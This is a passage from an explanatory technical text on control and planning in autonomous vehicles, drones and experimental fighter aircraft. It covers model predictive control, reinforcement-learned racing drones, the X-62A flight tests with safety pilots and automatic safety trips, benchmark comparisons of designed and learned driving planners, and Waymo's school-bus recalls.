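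The model also leaves out tyre slip. In the model, the wheels travel exactly in the direction they point, but a real tyre produces sideways force by slipping a little, and that force stops growing when the tyre reaches the limit of its grip. Correcting an error of one metre at 20 m/s initially requires a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s². A dry road can supply roughly eight times that, but on ice the correction might use all the available grip. Steering harder would then no longer turn the car faster, and margins calculated from the simple equations would not hold.

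### Model predictive control

The lane-keeping law reacts to the current error and takes no account of such limits. Model predictive control (MPC) does. The controller uses equations of motion to predict where a series of commands would take the vehicle, and searches for the series with the lowest cost. For the car above, it might choose 20 steering angles, one for each tenth of a second over the next two seconds, to minimise

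cost = sum over the 20 steps of (*y*² + *rδ*²),

where *r* sets how heavily steering counts against staying in the centre. The search considers only series that keep the wheels within their range, the tyres within their grip and the car inside the lane. The controller applies the first angle, discards the other 19, and repeats the whole calculation a tenth of a second later from the car's new position.

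If none of the limits affects the plan and the controller looks far enough ahead, the best command for this model is again −*k*₁*y* − *k*₂*ψ*, with gains that depend on *r*. MPC therefore adds most near the limits, for example by turning in earlier when the car won't have enough grip to do so later. Designers can often prove stability for MPC too, usually by requiring every predicted path to end in a state from which a simpler law can bring the vehicle back. But the proof assumes an accurate model, and the controller has to finish each search before the next command is due.

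On an ordinary car journey, the tyres usually stay well below their limits, so a simple model of the car is accurate enough, and a computer that can run a pedestrian detector has plenty of capacity for a steering calculation. Learning therefore has little to improve, and the learned vehicle controller in *Beyond Planning* has so far driven only in simulation. There is more room for learning to improve the control of racing drones and fighter aircraft.

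### Swift, a drone at its limits

A racing drone tilts and turns by running its four propellers at different speeds. At 100 km/h, the air flowing past the propellers produces forces that are hard to calculate, and the motors are often close to full power. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built Swift, the first autonomous drone to win races against champion human pilots using only its own sensors and computer (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023).

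Swift uses a learned network to find the corners of the racing gates in the camera image, and designed software combines them with motion-sensor readings and a map of the track to estimate the drone's position. A second learned network, with two layers of 128 neurons, then takes 31 numbers as input: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate, and 4 for its own previous command. It outputs the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each of three axes, the same commands a human pilot sends by radio. A designed PID controller in the drone's standard firmware converts these into commands for the four motors.

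The control network does the planning and the upper part of vehicle control in one step, so no separate trajectory passes between the two networks. Only the innermost loop is still designed.

The control network was trained in simulation by reinforcement learning. The reward rose as the drone approached the next gate. Smaller terms rewarded keeping the gate in view and giving smooth commands, and there was a penalty for crashing. Training ran 100 simulated drones in parallel for a total of 100 million steps and took 50 minutes on one workstation.

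Swift raced three human champions on a track with seven gates and won 15 of 25 races. It also recorded the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human. Four of its ten defeats followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower. Each side had advantages. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it had motion sensors, while the pilots on the ground could not feel the drone accelerate. The pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images a second, and the pilots could fly on after a crash if the drone still worked, which Swift had not learned to do.

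Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with a designed system that used MPC to follow a precomputed fastest path. The designed system had the fastest lap when the drone behaved exactly as the MPC's equations predicted and its position was known perfectly. With either more realistic aerodynamics or realistic errors in the position estimate, it could not complete a lap. Swift finished in every condition and lost only a little time.

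That result is weaker evidence for learning than it might seem, because two other networks trained by reinforcement learning failed in the same way. Unlike them, Swift had trained with a small amount of data from real flights. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this made the comparison unfair, so they also gave the other systems their model of the position errors. All of them improved, but only Swift reliably completed the track.

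### A network that drives the motors

If Swift's network commands more than the motors can deliver, the firmware in its designed inner loop prioritizes rotation and scales down all four motor signals, so the drone gets less thrust than commanded. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) removed this inner loop in *MonoRace*. Their control network has three layers of 64 neurons, reads the drone's estimated position and motion, and sends a command to each of the four motors 500 times a second. The only designed part beneath it is the electronics that drive the motors. The network can take a motor from zero to full power in two milliseconds.

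The layers above it are more conventional. A network marks the pixels that belong to a gate, but designed software finds the gate's corners, calculates the drone's position from them, and combines that position with motion sensor readings in a Kalman filter, a standard method for merging a prediction with noisy measurements.

An onboard computer processes the images, and the control network runs on the flight controller, a small chip with a 480 MHz processor. The network issues a command every two milliseconds. Each command takes roughly ten thousand multiplications, or about five million a second. MPC would have to complete a search in each two-millisecond interval. Bahnam and colleagues report that their system needs a fraction of the computing time of one that plans a trajectory and then tracks it. Most of their system's computing takes place during training, before the flight.

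The drone competed in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, in a race that allowed a single camera and no outside positioning system. The course was two laps through 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide. According to TU Delft, the university that entered the drone, it faced 13 other autonomous drones and human champions. It won the main time trial and then beat three human world champions in successive knockout rounds. The organisers timed its two knockout rounds before the final at 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and the best human time in the knockout was 19.14 seconds. Their results give no finishing time for either competitor in the final.

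Its top speed on the course was about 100 km/h. A more conventional entry, with separate modules for perception, planning and control, reached 43.2 km/h in the time trial, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). The teams' perception systems also differed, so the controller may account for only part of the gap.

The Delft team trained several networks and could gain speed by accepting less reliability. The most reliable network took about 23 seconds and completed 38 of its 43 flights, and most of its failures came from hardware faults or mistakes during development. The one that won the time trial took about 17 seconds and completed five of its seven flights. Both crashes happened because the drone accelerated harder than its accelerometer could measure, which corrupted the position estimate. The team then changed the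 software to replace the accelerometer reading with a value from a designed model, the equations of motion, whenever the two disagreed too much, and the remaining three flights succeeded.

In a separate race among four autonomous drones, the Delft drone flew into a slower one it was lapping. The Delft drone could not detect other drones, so a better controller would not have helped.

### Reinforcement learning in a fighter

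In a dogfight, unlike an air race on a fixed course, the best manoeuvre depends on an opponent who is also reacting. An MPC controller would need a model of the opponent's decisions to predict more than a moment ahead. With reinforcement learning, engineers can avoid writing that model by training a controller, usually called an agent, in fights against many simulated opponents.

In 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest between such agents flying simulated F-16s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes the runner-up, which switched between several policies, each trained for a different part of a fight. The runner-up beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five times out of five.

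AI agents first flew a real fighter in December 2022, against simulated opponents only. The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists four organisations that supplied agents for its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights that month, including those of its own agents, which practised combat at longer range.

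In 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights in the campaign, during which the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. They began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The flights showed that an agent could manoeuvre safely close to another aircraft, but Kohler does not report whether it beat the human pilot.

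According to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), the ACE agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot does. On an F-16 these inputs are requests to the flight control system, a designed component that moves the control surfaces. The aircraft needs this system because its designers made it less stable to improve its agility, and it does not return to steady flight by itself after a disturbance. The agents thus chose the manoeuvres and did the pilot's part of vehicle control, while the designed system still stabilised the aircraft. Search adds that an agent is unlikely to succeed if it has to move the control surfaces directly.

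Unlike any pilot in combat, they also received the opponent's position and movements from the system as fewer than a hundred numbers, so they did not have to interpret a radar or camera.

### Safety pilots and safety trips

Nobody had proved that the agents were safe, so the X-62A carried a safety pilot who could disengage the agent at any time. Kohler reports that the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights.

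The aircraft also has automatic safety trips, which date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system switches off the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to the safety pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) adds that the aircraft then handles like an ordinary F-16 again, and that experiments must stay within a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can withstand. The trips do not depend on how the agent works, so the test teams did not have to reassess the aircraft's safety for each new version of the agent. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes flying an agent, updating it from the flight data and flying it again within hours.

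A trip ends the test, which is a nuisance if the manoeuvre was meant to be close to a limit. Singletary and colleagues tried a gentler method on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of an agent. Their software continuously predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level turn back the way it came, and calculates the smallest margin *h* to any limit during that turn. It then blends the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

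command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × turn command, with *λ* = e^(−*βh*),

where the constant *β* sets how early the blending begins. Far from any limit, *λ* is almost 0 and the pilot has full control. At the limit it is 1. In one test the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. The g-force limit needed no blending, because the software simply capped the command. The measured g-force still went over by a fraction of a g, because the aircraft follows its commands with a lag.

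In these tests, the software sent the X-62A commands for load factor and roll rate. One designed layer converted the load factor into a pitch rate, and lower layers converted both rates into movements of the elevator, ailerons and rudder.

### Missile evasion, live sensors and the VENOM jets

The X-62A's next agents learned to evade missiles. The test flights took place in autumn 2025, and Lockheed Martin disclosed them in February 2026. Aerospace America describes about half a dozen flights with at least five agents, which Lockheed Martin built with students of the Air Force's test pilot school. The crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and let the agent respond to a simulated missile. They took back control when the missile had hit or missed, or when the aircraft exceeded a safety limit.

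The agents mostly flew recognisable evasive manoeuvres, such as rolling upside down and pulling. One needed to turn left, but banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. A human pilot would normally avoid this because people tolerate negative g badly, but an agent avoids it only if its training penalises it.

The learned part was choosing and flying the evasive manoeuvre. Aerospace America does not specify which commands the agents sent. If the agents used the route Singletary and colleagues describe, the same designed layers moved the control surfaces.

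The X-62A's 2026 flights addressed the missing perception. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that in April agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports a total of 27 intercepts in eight flights against a live target. An intercept is simpler than a dogfight, but the agent had to work from what a sensor could detect.

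The X-62A is a unique aircraft, built for experiments. The VENOM programme fits ordinary F-16s with equipment for AI agents, and Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that six are involved. The modified jets began flying in June 2026, at first to check that the new equipment worked safely. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had controlled one in flight, with a pilot on board who could switch between human and AI control. According to Stars and Stripes, the pilot flew the take-off.

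DARPA does not state which commands the VENOM agent sends, but it does state that the equipment works without changes to the jet's core software. The F-16's designed flight control system therefore presumably still stabilises the aircraft and moves its control surfaces. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* describes simulator tests to ensure that no command from an agent can take the aircraft outside its permitted range of flight conditions.

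### The gap between simulation and reality

All these agents learned in simulation, because reinforcement learning needs far more attempts, and far more crashes, than is practical with real aircraft. The Aviationist quotes Lockheed Martin's figure of billions of simulated missions for missile evasion. But a simulator is a designed model with errors, and an agent can learn to rely on them. Model errors also affect designed controllers, as the MPC drone showed, although an engineer can read the controller's equations and add a safety margin.

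Kaufmann and colleagues measured how real flight differed from simulated flight and added the differences to the simulator. They recorded three flights of the drone on the real track, about 50 seconds in all, while cameras in the hall measured its true position. The errors in the drone's own position estimates looked partly random, so they fitted a statistical model that could generate similar errors. The differences between real and simulated acceleration looked repeatable, so for each simulated moment they used the average difference from the five most similar recorded moments. The network then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. The correction was specific to that drone and track, and the perception system could fail if the track looked different, for example under different lighting.

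Bahnam and colleagues had no such cameras in Abu Dhabi, so they used domain randomisation, which gave each simulated flight different motors, drag and propeller efficiency. For most of the networks, most of these values varied by 40–50%. A network that can fly all these simulated drones has a good chance of flying the real one. The real drone completed its fastest lap even though the measured forces were sometimes more than 30% outside the values in the basic model.

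One of the networks that could not complete a lap in the comparison with Swift had also been trained with randomisation. Its training randomised a very simple model of the drone, whereas Bahnam and colleagues randomised one with detailed aerodynamic terms. This may explain the difference in results, and it suggests that randomisation works better when added to a good physical model than when used in place of one.

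The simulator used for the Delft networks predicted the real lap times well but the crash rates poorly, because it left out the errors in the drone's vision-based position estimate. The crash rate is the measure that matters for safety, and here it depended on the combination of perception and control.

In the fighter programmes, DARPA also reported some differences between simulation and the first X-62A flights, but no major problems. For missile evasion, the developers trained agents in simplified, randomised simulations, then moved the best ones to more detailed simulations before flying them. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes reproducing an agent's in-flight behaviour in the simulator, correcting the agent there and sending the new version to the aircraft within hours.

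Lockheed Martin reports more than 100 test points from those flights and calls the transfer to the real aircraft robust. The participants told Aerospace America that they were testing whether the agents behaved as they had in simulation, not whether the agents escaped every missile, since some scenarios offered no escape. By the formula used earlier for detectors, even 100 independent tests without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. The test points were also split among at least five agents, so the evidence for any one agent is weaker.

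## Planning: from written rules to learned behaviour

Rules for planning are harder to write down than rules for vehicle control, but easier than rules for perception. Most driving rules are easy to state individually, such as stopping at a red light, keeping a safe distance and staying out of the oncoming lane. It is harder to specify what the car should do when two rules conflict, or when obeying all of them would leave it standing still.

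### Fifteen candidates and a score

A typical designed planner generates several candidate trajectories, scores each one and sends the best to the vehicle controller. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple planner of this kind called PDM-Closed, which first searches a map for a lane centre line that follows the route. It then predicts where other road users will be over the next eight seconds by assuming they all keep their present speed and direction.

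To generate candidates, it uses the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula more than twenty years old:

acceleration = *a* × [1 − (*v* ÷ *v*₀)⁴ − (*d* ÷ *s*)²].

Here *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *d* the gap it should keep. The exponent 4 is a common choice. Suppose *a* is 1 m/s² and the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 12.5 m/s. On an empty road it accelerates at 0.59 m/s². If it is 20 metres behind another car and should keep a gap of 18 metres, its acceleration is −0.22 m/s², so it brakes gently.

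Dauner and colleagues could not find one target speed that suited every situation. Some values made the car aggressive and others made it too slow. PDM-Closed therefore runs the formula with five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, at each of three positions (on the centre line and one metre to either side), which gives 15 candidates. The planner simulates each one four seconds ahead, including how the controller would follow it, and scores the result on traffic rule compliance, progress and comfort. If even the best candidate would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

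Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, use a scoring formula of the same type:

score = collision × road × direction × movement × (7 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) ÷ 14.

Every term ranges from 0 to 1. The first three fall if the trajectory hits something, leaves the road or goes against traffic, and the fourth falls if the car barely moves. These four terms multiply the rest of the score, so a trajectory that goes completely off the road scores zero, however quick and comfortable it is.

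### An unprotected left turn

Suppose a car wants to turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. One candidate turns now, ahead of an approaching van, while the other creeps forward and lets the van pass. Both are safe enough to get full marks on the four multiplying terms, so the weighted average determines which scores higher.

Turning now leaves a time to collision of 2.1 seconds. The scale ends at 3 seconds, so this term is 0.7, while creeping scores 1. For progress, turning scores 1 and creeping 0.3, and both are comfortable:

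turn now: (7 × 0.7 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) ÷ 14 = 0.85

creep: (7 × 1 + 5 × 0.3 + 2 × 1) ÷ 14 = 0.75

The car turns. If passengers find this too bold, an engineer might raise the weight on time to collision from 7 to 14. The scores become 0.80 and 0.83, so the car waits.

But the new weight also applies when the car merges onto a motorway. With the same numbers, it now waits there too, until the slip road runs out and it has to join fast traffic from a standstill. The engineer can restore the old weight for merges, but then has to define a merge and decide what the car should do when it is turning left with an ambulance behind it. Each exception can interfere with earlier ones. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, engineers may spend years adding rules for rare situations that human drivers handle intuitively.

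The exact weights may matter less than this example suggests. When Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled the two largest weights, the average benchmark score changed by at most 0.33 points out of 100. But an average over more than a thousand scenarios can hide a change in a few difficult turns.

A planner also cannot choose a trajectory it never generates. PDM-Closed moves at most one metre from the centre line, which is too little to get round a car parked in the middle of the lane. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) describes how it brakes and stays where it is when every candidate trajectory breaks a rule. In Le Large and colleagues' tests of overtaking parked vehicles, PDM-Closed scored 9 out of 100.

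### Values that are hard to write down

Tesla replaced its hand-written planner with a network trained end to end. In a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, said that the old modular approach was easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

"Values" here can be as simple as the 7 and the 5 in the formula above, which set how much safety margin the car gives up to save time. Few drivers could put a number on that trade-off, but every recorded left turn shows how a driver made it, so a network can learn it from the recordings. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, made a similar point about describing a scene to the planner when he told Understanding AI that engineers cannot list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

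The argument for learning behaviour from human drivers is strongest for courtesy, comfort and judging gaps in traffic, where nobody has written down the right answer. It is weaker for traffic law, because the rules already exist and a network that copies drivers also copies their violations.

### ALVINN and DAVE-2

Neural networks were learning to steer from examples long before Tesla adopted the idea. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University presented ALVINN, a network that steered a van. Its main input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and it also used readings from a laser range finder. A single hidden layer of 29 units connected these inputs to 45 outputs, each representing a direction between sharp left and sharp right. Pomerleau trained the network on simulated road images labelled with the correct direction, and it then drove the van slowly along a path on the campus.

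Later versions learned from a few minutes of human driving. Since the driver stayed in the middle of the road, Pomerleau added copies of each image shifted sideways and labelled them with the steering that would bring the van back to the middle.

NVIDIA's DAVE-2 (2016) applied the same method with a much larger network, which the company later called PilotNet. It had about 250,000 weights and learned from roughly 72 hours of human driving. The car that collected the data had three cameras side by side. The left and right cameras showed the road as if the car had drifted, and the engineers adjusted the steering labels for those images to steer the car back. In road tests in New Jersey, DAVE-2 steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another, which the driver handled. Nebot and Berrio Perez attribute the method's revival in the 2020s to scale, as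 developers began training on millions of hours of driving from large fleets.

### How small errors compound

Both projects trained their networks on off-centre images to keep the vehicle from drifting further and further off course.

Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability *e* at each step, as long as the situation resembles its training data. Every step that the car spends off course costs 1. If the car always recovers before the next step, the expected cost of a drive of *T* steps is

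*e* × *T*.

Now suppose the network has never seen the road from off course and does not recover. A mistake at the first step costs *T*, one at the second step costs *T* − 1, and so on. Adding these up gives an expected cost of at most

*e* × [*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = *e* × *T*(*T* + 1) ÷ 2,

which grows with the square of *T*. The worst case is about twice as high. If *e* is only an average over the drive, all the mistakes might fall at the first step. The chance of a mistake there is then *e* × *T*, and its cost is *T*, so the expected cost is

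*e* × *T*².

With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100 (ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second), the expected cost is 0.1 if the car recovers and up to 10 if it does not. In the worst case, one drive in ten is off course from start to finish. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the lower figure and quadruples the higher one.

These are limits, and a network that can correct small errors stays near the lower one. Dauner and colleagues describe a small network, PDM-Open, that could not correct them. It predicts the car's path from its recent motion and the centre line, without any information about other vehicles. It scored 86 out of 100 in replay tests, the best of all the planners, but only 50 to 54 in closed loop. In one scenario, its small errors fed into its next predictions until the car left the road.

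### Corrections, perturbations and rewards

One remedy is to let the network drive and have an expert give the right action at every point the network reaches. Developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the network and repeat. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published this method in 2011 as DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The training data then covers the network's own mistakes, so the expected cost returns to roughly *e* × *T* if the expert could recover quickly from the same position. The teacher's labels that Gao and colleagues used for retraining were corrections of this kind.

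People find it awkward to say how they would steer a car that isn't responding to them. Developers can also learn from the moments when a supervising driver takes over. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that this saves developers from labelling every frame by hand.

Another remedy is to perturb the training data, as Pomerleau and NVIDIA did with their off-centre images. Modern versions move the car in a recorded scene and compute a path back. Engineers have to guess which errors matter, and a poor guess wastes the effort. Gao and colleagues, for example, tested models that were far more sensitive to a small rotation than to a small sideways shift.

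With reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation, the network learns from the results of its own actions throughout training. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner this way on 500 million simulated samples, using one computer with eight graphics processors. Earlier researchers had added up separate rewards for progress, position and heading. *CaRL* reports that a popular reward of this type failed when the batches of data used for each update were enlarged. A simpler reward still worked with the larger batches. It was based on how much of the route the car completed, with deductions for infractions.

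Reinforcement learning weakens Elluswamy's argument, because somebody again has to decide how to weigh progress against near misses. The reward function can be much shorter than a rulebook, but it is still a written statement of values. Waymo also uses a separate AI model, the Critic, to look for bad driving, from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, both in simulation and on the road.

### Rules against learning on nuPlan

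Dauner and colleagues tested planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each test lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map and the true position of every road user, so perception errors do not affect the results. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100, and causing a collision usually reduces it to zero for that scenario. Other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the tested car.

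PDM-Closed scored 92 in reactive traffic on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios. The plain IDM formula scored 77, and the best of three established learned planners scored 72. A version of PDM-Closed with a learned addition won the 2023 nuPlan competition, but the addition barely affected the driving because it changed only the part of the trajectory beyond two seconds, which the simulated controller did not use.

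PDM-Closed had some advantages that it would not have on a real street. Its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's own, and the reactive traffic follows the same IDM formula that PDM-Closed uses to generate its candidates. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced that traffic with a different simulation, the rule-based planners' scores fell. The scenarios also seem to require little foresight. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) reports that PDM-Closed scored 92.8 in non-reactive traffic with its constant-speed predictions and only 93.8 with perfect knowledge of the future, although it scored 41 with no predictions.

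Learned planners have since improved a great deal. The table gives closed-loop scores in reactive traffic. Test14-hard contains scenarios that are difficult for PDM-Closed, and interPlan adds unusual situations such as crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. Several scores come from the comparison in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026).

| Planner | Method | Val14 | Test14-hard | interPlan |
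|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Designed | 92.1 | 75.2 | 41.2 |
| Look's best planner on nuPlan | Designed | 90.4 | 79.3 | – |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 82.8 | 69.2 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | Imitation | 85.4 | – | 37.0 |
| Jaeger and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 90.6 | – | – |
| GIGAFLOW | Reinforcement learning | 93.8 | – | – |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, with rules | 92.9 | 82.0 | – |
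| Mosaic | Learned and designed | 94.2 | – | 54.1 |

The two planners trained by imitation alone still trail PDM-Closed in reactive traffic. GIGAFLOW, trained by reinforcement learning, beat PDM-Closed on Val14. It learned entirely by driving among simulated vehicles that learned alongside it, without any nuPlan recordings. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trained a learned planner on its own closed-loop mistakes, which raised its Test14-hard score from 65.3 to 78.4, still slightly below that of Look's designed planner.

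The best results come from combining designed and learned planners. Mosaic runs the rule-based PDM-Closed alongside a version of the learned planner FlowDrive that already includes some rules, and it chooses between their trajectories at every step with the formula given earlier. PDM-Closed's trajectory scored higher in 29% of steps and FlowDrive's in 19%, and they tied in the rest. On interPlan, neither planner scored above 45 on its own.

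Small differences between the top scores on Val14 now mean little. Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 collisions Mosaic still had there and found that no planner could have avoided ten of them, for example because the car was already in a collision when the scenario began.

### The same perception with a different planner

A planner on the road has to work with imperfect perception. Look tested planners under this condition by replacing only the planner of UniAD, the research model whose replay score had been misleading. Sixteen textbook planners took UniAD's detections, predictions and road outlines as input, without a detailed map, and drove in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images.

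Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's own and seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8 out of 100, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's. This textbook planner searches for a path around stationary obstacles and then optimises the steering and speed along it. In 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car 31 times and the textbook planner hit it 13 times. When another car steered straight at the test car, the textbook planner did no better than UniAD's, because it relied on UniAD's predictions, which did not include the turn.

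UniAD dates from 2023, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. The experiment is more useful for identifying which part of a system caused a crash. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner finished the route using the same perception, so UniAD's planner caused the crash. In 131 others, both planners hit a car, and Look could not determine whether perception or planning was the cause. Determining this would require repeating the runs with the true position of every object.

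### Why robotaxis passed stopped school buses

Investigators cannot rerun a real incident with another planner, so they depend on what the car recorded. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing. Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

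The affected cars had stopped, or were stopping, for the bus, but then drove on because the software flagged them as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature that keeps the cars out of such vehicles' way had not caused this behaviour before August 2025, when a software release changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. The software then began flagging the cars as being in the way. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions. In November it updated all 3,067 vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority.

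By this account, the cars responded correctly to the bus at first, and the failure was in prediction and planning. Two sensible aims conflicted, as safety and progress do in a left turn, and a change to one component exposed the conflict in another. Waymo does not state in the filing whether engineers wrote these priorities or the system learned them.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, describes a different kind of incident, in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the update. The car stopped and asked a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Here a person misidentified what the car was looking at. The board has not yet determined the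 probable cause. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so a network that imitated that traffic would have learned to break the law.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA has yet to establish their causes. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citations since March. That does not rule out further violations, since the first known one, in 2025, did not lead to a citation.

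Two other Waymo recalls differ in how clearly the fault can be traced to perception or planning. In April 2026 an empty car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove into it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The fault was in planning, since the car had detected the hazard. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive.

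The following month, seven cars drove between cones into closed motorway lanes near San Francisco. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The software update addressed both problems.

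## What passes between perception and planning

Waymo's account of the motorway closures did not make clear whether its cars had failed to recognise the construction zone or had recognised it and given it too little weight. To answer that question, engineers need a human-readable record of what perception passed to planning. They choose the form of that information in a modular system, but it may be learned during training if the system is jointly trained.

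### Object lists, grids and features

When a woman stands at the kerb looking over her shoulder at the traffic, an object list describes her with about ten numbers: a class, a position in three dimensions, the length, width and height of a box, a heading, and a velocity along the ground. The list doesn't record that she is looking over her shoulder, so the planner cannot take it into account. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) makes this objection to modular systems in general, arguing that a planner given only object locations cannot use any other visual cue. The list also omits whatever the detector scored below its threshold.

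An occupancy grid includes objects that match none of the detector's classes, so Applied Intuition's *S2GO* (2026) recommends using occupancy alongside bounding boxes. A plain grid doesn't record which cells belong to the same object or where that object is heading, and the software uses computing time on empty space.

Learned features can carry far more information than a list of objects, but training determines what they mean. A bird's-eye view of 200 by 200 cells with 256 features in each holds about 10 million numbers, compared with 500 for a list of 50 objects. The woman's posture may be among them, but engineers need another model to find it. Even then, the features may add little to what the car's output already reveals. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines this for VAD, a research planner, by comparing 512 of its internal numbers with 24 readable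 ones that describe the driving command, the car's own state and the planned path.

Some systems drop the perception tasks and pass image features straight to the planner, with no defined interface. But *NTR* (2026) explains that recent planners of this type first compress the features into a small set of "scene tokens", which can lose information just as an object list does. *MOJITO* (2026) similarly criticizes planners that receive a compact summary of the scene and cannot go back to the sensor data for more.

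The interface also determines whether an error in the driving can correct the perception network. Suppose the detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.40, the object list includes only scores above 0.5, and the planned path runs into her. Training has to work out how a small change in the score would have changed the plan. It would have changed nothing, because 0.41 is also below 0.5. The gradient is zero, and the detector learns nothing from the mistake. Now suppose the planner receives the probability itself, in an occupancy cell, and adds up a cost for each path:

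cost of crossing a cell = probability that it is occupied × penalty.

Raising the probability by 0.01 raises the cost by a hundredth of the penalty, so training has a gradient to send back.

| Interface | What is lost | What a person can inspect | Can training signals flow back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object list | Posture, odd shapes, anything below the threshold | Each object's class, position and speed | Through positions and speeds, but not through the choice of what to list |
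| Occupancy grid | Identity and intention, unless predicted separately | Which space counts as filled | Yes, if the cells hold probabilities |
| Learned features | Whatever training did not find useful | Little without another model to decode them | Yes |
| No defined interface | Whatever training did not find useful | Sensor data and the final trajectory | Yes |

Gradients can pass through an interface that people can read. MIND-Stack trained its localisation network by passing gradients back through an ordinary position. *PLAN-S* (2026) inserts a readable map between the learned features and the planner, with separate layers for moving obstacles, static obstacles, off-road areas and drivable ground. The planner also receives the features, so the map does not show everything that influenced the plan.

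Object lists are also easier to keep stable. Autoware's operators can replace a planner because the new one reads the same kind of list. If developers retrain a network that produces features, the numbers in its output may change meaning, so they usually have to retrain the planner too.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records.

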